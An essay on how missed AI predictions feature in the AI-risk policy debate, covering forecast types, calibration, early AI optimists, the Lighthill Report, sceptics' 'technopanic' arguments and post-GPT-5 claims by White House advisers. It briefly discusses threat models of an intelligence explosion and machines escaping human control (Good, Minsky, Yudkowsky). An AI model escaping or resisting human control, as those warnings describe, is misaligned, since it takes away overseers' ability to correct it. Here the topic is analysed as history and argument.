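# How failed AI forecasts are used in the debate about AI risk

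## AI forecasts and what counts as a failed one

Researchers have been predicting when machines will match human intelligence since about the 1950s, when artificial intelligence (AI) became a field. Many of the dates they gave have passed. Some of the same people, and many others since, have also warned that such machines could escape human control or even cause human extinction. In the current dispute over how seriously governments should take these warnings, sceptics often point to the missed dates and argue that there is little reason to trust forecasters who were wrong before. Those who defend the warnings reply that a danger can be real even if it arrives later than predicted, or that fewer forecasts have failed than it seems.

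Much of this dispute depends on what the forecaster claimed. People in public debate conflate at least five kinds of claim, and different evidence would show each to be wrong.

### Five kinds of claim

A *capability forecast* predicts that AI will be able to do a stated thing by a stated date, and it fails if no AI can do it by then. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, made a clear one in 1957 when he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer could beat the champion in 1967, and none did until IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. That failure was easy to judge because chess has a recognized champion. Most current forecasts are about AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions of AGI vary so much that the same forecast can succeed under one and fail under another.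 *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a very strict definition, which requires AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Even self-driving vehicles that automated every driving job would not meet it.

Predictions about *adoption and jobs* concern what employers and customers do with a capability once it exists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, advised people to "stop training radiologists now" because software would outperform them within five years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects such failures, lists this as false because the number of American radiologists has grown. The head count is good evidence against the advice, but only a test on scans can show whether software reads them better than a radiologist. The site also cites growing employment of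 physicians against the investor Vinod Khosla, who in 2012 expected technology to replace 80 percent of what doctors do within a decade. Khosla's figure was about tasks, so checking it would require measuring tasks, and his prediction would probably fail that test too.

A *dated prediction of catastrophe* fails when the date passes without the disaster. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. The prediction about superhuman intelligence had a deadline of 2023, but the one about the end of the human era has no exact date.

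A *conditional warning* claims that harm will follow if a machine reaches some capability without safeguards. It gives no date, so the passage of time alone cannot refute it. The evidence against it would be a machine that has the capability, lacks the safeguards and does no harm, preferably in more than one case. Until such a machine exists, people can only examine the reasoning. Sceptics find this unsatisfactory, with some justification, because a bad argument can go untested for as long as a good one.

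The last category is *proposals to regulate at some threshold*, such as a licence for any system trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or a ban on systems with a listed ability. These are recommendations, so no event can prove them false. A critic can show that the threshold measures the wrong thing or that the rule would do more harm than good. Someone who thinks AGI is forty years away can still support such a rule, because it would bind nobody until a system crosses the threshold.

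### Probability, median, mode and scenario

Careful forecasters seldom name one year. They spread probabilities over many years, and the resulting set of probabilities is their *timeline*. Suppose a forecaster gives these odds for the first year in which human-level AI exists:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
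| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 25% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

The *mode*, or most likely year, is 2027. The *median* is 2030, the year when the total probability that human-level AI has arrived passes 50%. A journalist who writes that this expert "predicts human-level AI in 2027" reports the mode correctly but misleads readers, because the expert sees an 80% chance that it won't arrive by the end of that year.

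A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027 expects that it probably won't happen, so its absence doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Judging whether 20% was a good estimate requires many similar forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of twenty unrelated events a 20% chance, about four should happen. If none did, that would be strong evidence that the probabilities were too high, because there is only about a 1% chance of that result when the probabilities are right. The match between stated probabilities and how often events happen is called *calibration*. A single miss would be much stronger evidence against a forecast of 95% for 2027.

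The rule applies equally to sceptics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of their strictly defined AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, in an essay for a contest whose judges' estimates ran from about 10% to 45%. If that AGI has not arrived by then, that will not prove the judges wrong, because all of them also thought that outcome more likely.

Some forecasts combine a range with a best guess. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the most prominent people warning of human extinction from AI, guessed that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions gives 2010 as the due date, but it was not fair to call the guess a failure until after 2020, when the whole range had passed.

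A *scenario* is a detailed story of one possible future, and its authors need not think it more likely than not. AI 2027, a story of rapid AI progress from 2025, is the example most people in this debate have in mind. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, because each added step also has to happen as described. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance, given the ones before, have about a 35% chance of all happening. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach their 0.4% by multiplying the chances of ten steps, which range from 16% to 95%, and they concede that any method which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". It is therefore no surprise when a scenario gets some detail wrong, and judging it depends on what odds its authors gave it, if any.

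### The argument in four steps

With these distinctions in hand, the argument from failed forecasts is easy to set out:

1. Someone made a prediction about AI.
2. The prediction failed.
3. Therefore the person who made it, or the outlook behind it, is unreliable.
4. Therefore policy should not act on that person's warnings, or on warnings from people who share the outlook.

Steps 1 and 2 are matters of fact, but they go wrong more often than one might expect. The quotation may be doubtful, or the critic may have read a forecaster's most likely date as a promise. Step 3 is a conclusion about a whole *track record*, meaning all the forecasts a person or group has made, and it is usually based on a few misses. Step 4 is the inference that someone who was wrong about dates is also wrong about dangers. This inference is easiest to defend when the failed prediction was confident, had a date, and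 concerned the same danger as the warning now before the government. It is weakest when the failed prediction was a date for a capability and the warning is conditional.

People can doubt the warnings without citing failed forecasts. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts objections to concern about AI into six groups. The first he discusses is that superintelligent machines are hundreds or thousands of years away, so work on their dangers is a waste for now. This objection is itself a forecast about AI capabilities, however, and can be checked in the same ways as the others.

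### What Simon, Good and Minsky predicted

The first five entries in the Archive are predictions by Simon, by the mathematician I. J. Good, and by Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). These predictions differ more than their appearance together on such lists suggests.

Simon's most quoted line is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions takes it from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* and sets the deadline at 1985, but the line dates from a 1960 essay, which would make the deadline 1980. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, thinks people exaggerate this one. In the same passage, Simon expected workers to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such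 as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This means people would do the jobs they were relatively best at, even if machines could do every job better. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) also treats that principle as central to the essay.

The context shows that Simon was not predicting mass unemployment, since people could keep some jobs that machines were able to do. But his capability forecast still failed, because he wrote without qualification that machines would be able to do every job by the date he gave. In another sentence from 1960, which the historian Thomas Haigh quotes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column in *Communications of the ACM*, Simon predicted that machines would become capable of replacing "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years". Simon was not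 an alarmist. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) called automation a "bogeyman" and argued that people should worry about population, poverty and the bomb instead. Because his mistake was an optimist's, it is odd evidence against people who worry about AI.

Good (1965) made both a dated forecast and a conditional warning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it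 under control". He attached no date to this warning. He opened the article by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early, so he was not asking anyone to stop.

Good changed his forecast several times. Muehlhauser found a 1959 guess that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 Good gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century, and by 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists the 1965 sentence as a closed failure. No such machine appeared, but "more probable than not" could mean 55%, and events with a 55% chance fail to happen nearly half the time. The full series of dates is much stronger evidence that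 Good misjudged the timing than the 1965 sentence alone. None of this is evidence for or against his condition about control.

Minsky may not have made the remark attributed to him. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" to expect a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Darrach added that colleagues thought this a little optimistic and often said fifteen years. Muehlhauser collected three accounts of Minsky's denial. The AI historians Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier each record that he repudiated the quotation in writing when the article came out, and he called it "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, complained of other quotations that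 were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name (it was Shakey), called Alan Turing "Ronald", and credited the robot with abilities far beyond those it had.

Minsky seems to have disowned the remark immediately, well before the eight years were up and a failed forecast gave him an obvious reason to. That timing makes his denial easier to believe, as does Darrach's carelessness elsewhere. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists the quotation as a failure without mentioning the dispute. A safer example for critics is Minsky's 1967 claim, written under his own name, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

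Within a few pages of the disputed date, Darrach's *Life* article also printed an undated warning from Minsky that people might never get control back from the computers once they had lost it. It also reported the view of Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert that the control problem must be solved before computers take charge of systems essential to society. The article thus contains a capability forecast, a conditional warning and a threshold proposal, but only the forecast had a deadline, which was 1978.

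The famous optimists were in the minority by 1972, though they may not have been ten years earlier. In a survey that year of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, which Muehlhauser reproduces, 27% expected adult human-level machine intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty, and 42% in more than fifty.

### Dreyfus, Lighthill and the money

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used such forecasts in an argument before most of them had come due. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had hired him as a consultant to assess the AI work of Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) began with four predictions that Simon had made in 1957. Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that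 critics valued, and that psychological theories would take the form of computer programs. Dreyfus granted that it was too early for a final test and compared the predictions with progress so far. Newell and Simon's own chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. A supposedly new geometrical proof, which one reviewer had praised as one that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed, dated from around 300 AD. By Dreyfus's count, the first forecast to fail outright was Herbert Gelernter's 1960 prediction that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later.

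In the failed forecasts, Dreyfus saw a pattern of quick early success followed by unexpected difficulty. He argued that this happened because people cope with ambiguity and pick out what matters in ways that step-by-step programs could not reproduce. Readers could check that explanation as well as the forecasters' reputations. The reaction was angry. Papert drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" that addressed the charge that Simon had hidden his difficulties. Muehlhauser, who had expected to side with the AI researchers, read Dreyfus's original critique and concluded that he was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

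Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. McCarthy, in his review of the report, described its purpose as helping the Council decide on requests for support. Lighthill spent two months on the survey, which the Council published with responses from four scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*). Under the heading "Past disappointments" he wrote of the "lamentable failure" of inflated predictions. He considered the objection that, since some researchers admitted they had been naive, it might be fairer to judge the field by its achievements than by its early hopes. He replied that other respected scientists were still making such predictions, and had written to him of an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and of machines beyond human intelligence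 by 2000. While such claims were being made, he argued, "one may be wise to compare the predictions of the past against performance".

This is very nearly the four-step argument, except that the predictions were promises rather than warnings of danger, and the policy in question was whether to keep funding the research. Like Dreyfus, Lighthill also had a technical reason, the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must search increases explosively as its store of knowledge grows. He was right about both dates in his letters. He also judged that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but an ordinary phone can now do it.

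Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, an article by an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that British funding for basic AI research "dried up quickly as a result" and did not recover until a government programme in the 1980s. Failed predictions were only one cause. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues from Lighthill's papers that he had always thought the best research was tied to practical problems, and shows that the Council had steered the supposedly independent report beforehand. Haigh goes further, arguing that the Council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh.

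The US government had already stopped funding machine translation after a damning expert review in 1966, which is probably the clearest case of a field losing money because it fell short of expectations. Congress contributed much to the wider US funding squeeze of the 1970s by barring the Pentagon's research agency, in 1973, from paying for work without direct military relevance. Haigh doubts that AI as a whole shrank in those years. Membership of the main American association of AI researchers grew from 1,241 when Lighthill's report came out to 3,500 by the middle of 1978.

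## The argument that past doomsayers were wrong

Dreyfus and Lighthill held failed promises against AI researchers. Since 2023, opponents of new AI rules have made a similar argument using failed warnings, mostly from outside AI. They say that predictions of ruin from technology or population growth have nearly always been wrong, so governments should doubt the newest one until the people making it prove their case.

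### Why a bad record counts

Someone who hears a new warning of catastrophe can begin with a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases used to estimate the odds of a new one. Insurers do this when they estimate a new driver's risk from the accident rate of other drivers of the same age. If one in fifty past warnings of catastrophe came true, the odds against the new one are 49 to 1 before considering the evidence specific to it. If the evidence about AI is ten times likelier to turn up when the warning is true than when it is false, the odds shorten to about 5 to 1 against, a probability of roughly 17%. These figures are invented, and nobody in this debate has made a proper count, but they show why a worse record of past warnings means that a new one needs stronger evidence.

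Bailey (2023), science correspondent for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, made this argument in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* by listing earlier predictions of disaster. The philosopher Bertrand Russell said in 1963 that nuclear weapons made the odds about three to one against humanity surviving the century. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, expected 75 percent of animal species to die out before 2000. In 2002 the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, with consequences that might include human extinction. Bailey concluded that people should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt".

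All four predictions had dates, so it is fair to judge them against what happened. Ehrlich and Ripley were wrong by enormous margins. Russell's prediction is weaker evidence for the argument, because he allowed a one-in-four chance of survival, and things with a one-in-four chance often happen.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, makes a more sweeping argument. James A. Lewis, who directed the CSIS technology programme, treats the alarm about AI as one more in a long line of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". He cites the *New Republic*, which announced an age of famine in 1964, though obesity became the widespread problem. He also cites writers in the early 1970s who thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people. It now has 8 billion.

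Another of Lewis's examples weakens his argument. In 2019 a pundit warned of a coming pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions. Lewis counts this as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years, but that figure includes only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit probably overstated the toll, but a deadly pandemic did begin within about a year of the warning.

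Lewis allows one exception, nuclear war, which he writes did pose an existential threat that governments reduced by dismantling weapons. He thinks it also inspired the imaginary catastrophes, through decades of films about science out of control. He is certain that those who warn of extinction from AI are wrong, and writes that the question is not whether they are right, "since they are not". The historical argument does not justify that certainty. A poor record of past warnings makes a new one less likely to be right, but does not rule it out. The only other reason Lewis gives is his assertion that no technology except nuclear weapons has ever had the potential for such a catastrophe.

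### Panics over new machines

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) applied the argument only to technology. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a "moral panic" in which people believe it will destroy the world or society. He pointed readers to the Pessimists Archive, a collection of such fears from past decades. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reported that Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote the piece because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. Andreessen conceded that many new technologies have had bad effects, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. He objected that panic inflates a concern that may be legitimate until nobody can deal with it sensibly.

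Andreessen's most developed case is about jobs. People predicted mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019, he writes, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. He says that when a machine lets a firm produce more with less, the firm's prices fall. Customers spend what they save on other things, and businesses have to hire people to supply them. People who expect permanent unemployment, he argues, wrongly assume a fixed amount of work. He believes the same cycle would continue even if AI could do all existing human work. History supports this claim less well, because no earlier machine could also do the new jobs.

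In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) offer policymakers a guide to recognizing a "technopanic", their term for an intense public and political reaction to a new technology. The signs include religious language about the end times, references to *The Terminator*, and calls for sweeping state control that don't mention its downsides. They grant that algorithms "can pose real threats" and that many critics of AI argue calmly, but they object to rhetoric meant to frighten people into extreme measures.

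As evidence that this rhetoric affects the public, the primer cites two Monmouth University polls, in which the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence rose from 44% in 2015 to 56% in 2023. But Monmouth published the second poll in February 2023, before either of the two open letters that the primer treats as the height of the panic. Something else must have caused the rise, perhaps the arrival of ChatGPT a few months before the poll.

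The primer also forecasts that the "doomsaying" will not stay so dominant, on the grounds that fears about a technology rise, peak and then fall as people get used to it. It gives no date for this. More than two years later, Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, still complained of "undue AI alarmism" and pointed out that the history of technology is full of apocalyptic warnings.

### What precaution costs

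The historical argument also has to show that acting on a false alarm can do harm, because otherwise a government could act on all of them. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues give nuclear power as their example. They write that fear of nuclear weapons spread to nuclear energy and held back a cheap and plentiful source of power for decades, and that closing existing plants causes more deaths than it prevents. The example suits their purpose because it shows how a warning about one danger can lead to harmful policy on something else.

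Their other main example, electricity, is less convincing. They describe a "massive panic" over electric power and argue that policymakers would have done great harm if they had responded with restrictions. But policymakers in New York did respond. After live wires killed several people in 1889, the mayor had crews cut down unsafe overhead lines, and companies moved their cables underground, yet electricity still spread.

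Bailey worries more about what precaution would keep people from learning. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said companies should develop powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive. Bailey replied that this demands nearly perfect foresight, which the record shows people do not have. He preferred the approach of OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4, which said it would release less powerful systems first and learn from what went wrong. That approach works only if people can recover from the first serious mistake, and those who fear extinction deny that they can.

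Andreessen and Thierer both think the greatest danger is losing to China. Thierer (2024) told Congress's Joint Economic Committee in June that if "fear-based policies" slow American AI, "then China wins". This is also a warning about the future, but neither man applies his own rule about past alarms to it.

### Who profits from fear

Sceptics usually say that intelligent people keep issuing warnings that turn out wrong because fear is profitable. Andreessen borrows an idea from economists who studied the American prohibition of alcohol. "Baptists" wanted the ban because they sincerely thought drink was ruining society, and "bootleggers" wanted it because they would make money selling illegal alcohol. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who believe in the danger, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. He thinks some apparent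 Baptists are also bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to criticize AI.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues divide the field in a similar way. Companies engage in "AI Panic Marketing", which suggests that a product dangerous enough to end the world must also be powerful enough to be worth buying. Campaigners practise "Panic-as-a-Business". According to the primer, the Future of Life Institute received $665.8 million in cryptocurrency from one donor, Vitalik Buterin, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, spent nearly half a billion dollars on training people to work against "rogue AI". The press gains too. A *Guardian* editor said that his paper's article on worst cases for AI had drawn five times as many readers as the one on best cases.

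The primer also reports that Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories of the pause letter and found that most did not expect the apocalypse described in parts of it. Many were more worried about problems AI already causes. The letter therefore overstated how many experts feared extinction, as the primer points out, but these signatories were not promoting fears of an apocalypse either.

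The sceptics have interests of their own. Andreessen co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and his essay ends by saying that he and the firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. Alan Jacobs, who published a critically annotated copy of the essay, remarks that Andreessen questions everyone's motives except his own. Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and served on an AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby. Taylor Barkley directs public policy at the Abundance Institute, which favours rapid technological progress. Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communications researcher and a former visiting fellow at the University of Southern California.

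A motive is a reason to check someone's claim more carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong. Andreessen himself writes that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives" without considering the arguments.

### Doom without a date

Ehrlich could be shown to be wrong because he named a decade. Many warnings about AI have no date, and Andreessen thinks this makes them worse. He asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. He says the only answer he gets is that he can't prove it won't happen. If he is right that these warnings can't be tested, they have an unfair advantage in any comparison of forecasting records.

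Andreessen's own predictions also lack deadlines. He writes that every child will have an infinitely patient AI tutor, but doesn't say when. He also writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", a claim that can't have a deadline because it covers all future time.

The disagreement may be easier to test than he suggests. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. On human extinction, the guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, and seldom in their values or their views of the present facts. Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, argued from history, among other premises, that countermeasures have followed whenever a breakthrough has created a threat. He added that AI advances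 will spread quickly through the industry, so no one will keep a decisive lead. His opponent, Roman Yampolskiy, replied in effect that extinction allows no second try. Both of LeCun's premises could be tested against evidence, but evidence about Yampolskiy's might come too late.

Across all topics, Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. They suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length. People who carry the burden of proof would feel that way, but the difference is small.

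### Catalogues of failure

People who make this argument have had a reference work since 2026, the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions. Visitors to the site can sort forecasts by subject or decade, view them on a timeline, and submit new ones. Its web address alludes to the boy who cried wolf. Each entry gives the forecaster's credentials, the quotation and the year the forecast falls due. An entry is either "closed", meaning falsified, with a short explanation, or "open", like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 case for superhuman AI by 2033. The site has no category for forecasts that came true, so readers cannot use it to work out what share of forecasts failed.

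Despite its theme of crying wolf, the collection is much better evidence that people in the AI business promise too much than that people who fear AI are alarmists. Of the first nineteen entries, which date from 1958 to 2018, only Vinge's mentions an end to the human era. Most of the others come from enthusiasts and businesspeople. Mark Zuckerberg's entry quotes one of his company's goals. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second "either now or in the near future", and the site added the five-year deadline.

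Thierer used failed forecasts this way in an appendix to his testimony. He quotes Simon's twenty-year prediction and the remark that Minsky disowned, treats both as genuine statements of the late 1960s, and uses them to explain why enthusiasm for AI collapsed in the 1970s. In the same testimony he relies on newer optimistic forecasts, including one that AI will add trillions of dollars to the world economy. Adrian Cox, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, drew a different lesson from the same history in a study for investors. According to 张's summary in *人工智能70年* ("Seventy Years of Artificial Intelligence"), Cox found repeated booms and busts since 1956 but also stressed how easily people underestimate exponential growth.

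### What the argument is meant to stop

Bailey argued against the six-month pause and against Yudkowsky's more drastic demand to shut down advanced AI development everywhere and, if necessary, to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also endorsed the economist Robin Hanson's view that it is too early to regulate AI at all. Lewis argued against something milder, the dozens of published norms for responsible AI, which he thinks would stifle economies if legislators turned them into law.

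Weiss-Blatt and colleagues oppose a long list of measures:

- licences for developers of the most powerful systems, and caps on the computing power they may use;
- tracking technology built into AI chips;
- rules obliging companies to report their customers to the government;
- nationalized laboratories, or a single secure "island" where all work on the most advanced AI would take place.

These differ greatly in cost and in whom they would bind, but the primer gives the same advice for all of them, which is that policymakers should respond to "actual harms, not hypothetical ones". Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, which anyone may download and modify. He would rely on existing criminal law against misuse and have governments use AI for defence.

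Thierer made the most concrete proposal to Congress, a "learning period moratorium" on new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes. During the moratorium, federal departments would review how far existing rules covered the risks, and Congress could then fill any gaps with narrow remedies. The moratorium would also override burdensome state and local rules that conflicted with national policy. According to the primer, state legislatures had nearly 600 AI bills before them that spring, and Congress had nearly 100.

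## Officials and industry leaders who say events have refuted the warnings

Andreessen and Thierer cited other people's mistaken forecasts, many of them about famine or older machines. Since August 2025, two White House advisers and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia have gone further, claiming that recent developments in AI have refuted the people who warn about it. If they are right, this is better evidence than Ehrlich's failed famine predictions, because it involves the same technology and often the same forecasters. The strength of their case depends largely on which forecasts the developments contradict.

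### David Sacks's "Goldilocks" post

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* condensed the 600-word post, and *David Sacks is correct*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted all of it with approval. According to Sacks, the warnings assumed a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. He offered three observations to show that the opposite was happening.

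He wrote that the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks", with five American companies competing at the frontier. This was accurate and has stayed roughly true. In November 2026, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored about the same on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Clustering also counts against what some of the best-known pessimists expected. In a long debate in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project could suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world, while Robin Hanson expected many projects to advance together and borrow from one another. So far the industry has developed more as Hanson expected. But Yudkowsky's argument, like Good's, was mainly about what happens once a machine can do AI research as well as the people who built it. No model could do that in August 2025, so the clustering is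 better evidence about the period before that point than about what would follow.

Sacks also observed that companies kept leapfrogging each other, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". This does show that no company had achieved a takeoff by August 2025, but few forecasters, if any, had thought one likely by then. Sacks could compare only the models companies had released, and one company might have held a large lead in private. However, in July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems not yet on general release, which is some evidence against such a lead.

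His remaining observation, that models were specializing "in personality, modes, coding and math" instead of one model becoming all-knowing, is the weakest. Coding and math are among the most important skills for AI research, so a model that specialized in them would be a more likely starting point for self-improvement than one with broad knowledge of everything else.

Sacks qualified his argument twice. After the three observations, he wrote that the race "is highly dynamic so this could change". Near the end, he conceded that there was "no guarantee that this continues", since the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. With these caveats, the post is a fair description of the summer of 2025, but the caveats don't fit well with the opening sentence, in which he treats the question as settled.

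The post also tried to answer fears about control and jobs. Sacks wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check their work. That would reassure someone who fears that a machine will invent its own goals, but it does less to address the fear that a capable machine will pursue a badly specified goal that people gave it. On employment, he called apocalyptic predictions "as overhyped as AGI itself". *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) contrasted this claim with a survey by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which layoffs rose 140% in July 2025 and nearly half of them had some connection to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoffs is too little evidence to show whether the predictions are overhyped.

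Several other accounts of AI risk don't depend on a single leader. Criminals or governments might use AI for cyberattacks, or rival companies might neglect safety because each fears falling behind. Sacks thinks competition makes people safer, and he quotes the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expects a "balance of power" among many combinations of people and AI. Competition probably protects against the outcome Sacks fears most, an alliance of corporate and state power that censors the public, but it worsens the risk of misuse. If five companies are months apart, a dangerous ability in one company's model will soon appear in the others. Sacks himself estimates that open-source models then offer 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost.

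### How GPT-5 became evidence in Washington

Most of the expectations that GPT-5 failed to meet came from people selling AI. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". He had earlier suggested that it might arrive that year. GPT-5 came out in August and, in Goldman's words, "landed with a thud". Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term AGI, said the model was nowhere near true AGI. By then Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term" and Sacks was calling it overhyped.

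GPT-5's improvement looked small partly because OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4, so regular users had already seen most of the gains. Only one notable model had come out between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-5 was also a family of models, with software that sent each question to either a fast, cheap model or a slower, more careful one. OpenAI had designed it to keep costs down and had not made it dramatically larger, so its reception was poor evidence about what a much larger model would do.

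Policymakers were unlikely to follow these details. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, argued that OpenAI should have saved the name GPT-5 for a bigger step. It predicted that officials would adopt the popular story of an inevitable slowdown and feel less urgency about preparing for powerful AI, and it cited Sacks's post as an example.

The White House had chosen its policy before GPT-5 launched, though, and the launch gave officials a new argument for it. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, had already left out any mention of AGI. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, praised that omission eight days before the launch. It objected that nobody could define AGI clearly, which would hold however good GPT-5 turned out to be.

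An opinion piece in Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, used the same disappointment to argue for the opposite policy. It urged Congress to treat AI hype like any other claim that can move markets, and added that a company unable to manage a product launch would be a poor guardian of AGI if it ever built it.

### "Effectively proven wrong"

Sriram Krishnan, then the senior White House policy adviser on AI, went further than Sacks. In a post on X written between GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025 and the first days of September, he called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". At least one later summary wrongly attributes the remark to an interview Krishnan gave the *Financial Times* on 3 July 2026, but the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was already answering it ten months earlier. Two accounts of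 the interview, PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) and the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *特朗普前AI顾问：总统反对严厉监管 不会设立专门审批机构* (2026), are about licensing and do not include the remark.

Mowshowitz accepted much of the sceptics' case. He agreed that OpenAI had botched the launch of GPT-5 and that the model was only a modest advance on the company's previous best. He also acknowledged that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had been wrong to predict in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He took this as a reason to trust Anthropic's forecasts less.

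Mowshowitz disagreed with Krishnan about the word "imminent". He thought the remark reasonable if the word meant within six months or a year. But governments have to plan further ahead than that, and a forecast that AGI might arrive within several years could not have failed by September 2025. He compared Krishnan to someone who hears in 1906 that a war between the great powers is becoming more likely, and announces in 1911 that the danger has passed because no war has come. The comparison illustrates the logic well, but it is persuasive partly because readers know that war broke out in 1914. A sceptic could instead choose a war that people expected and that never came.

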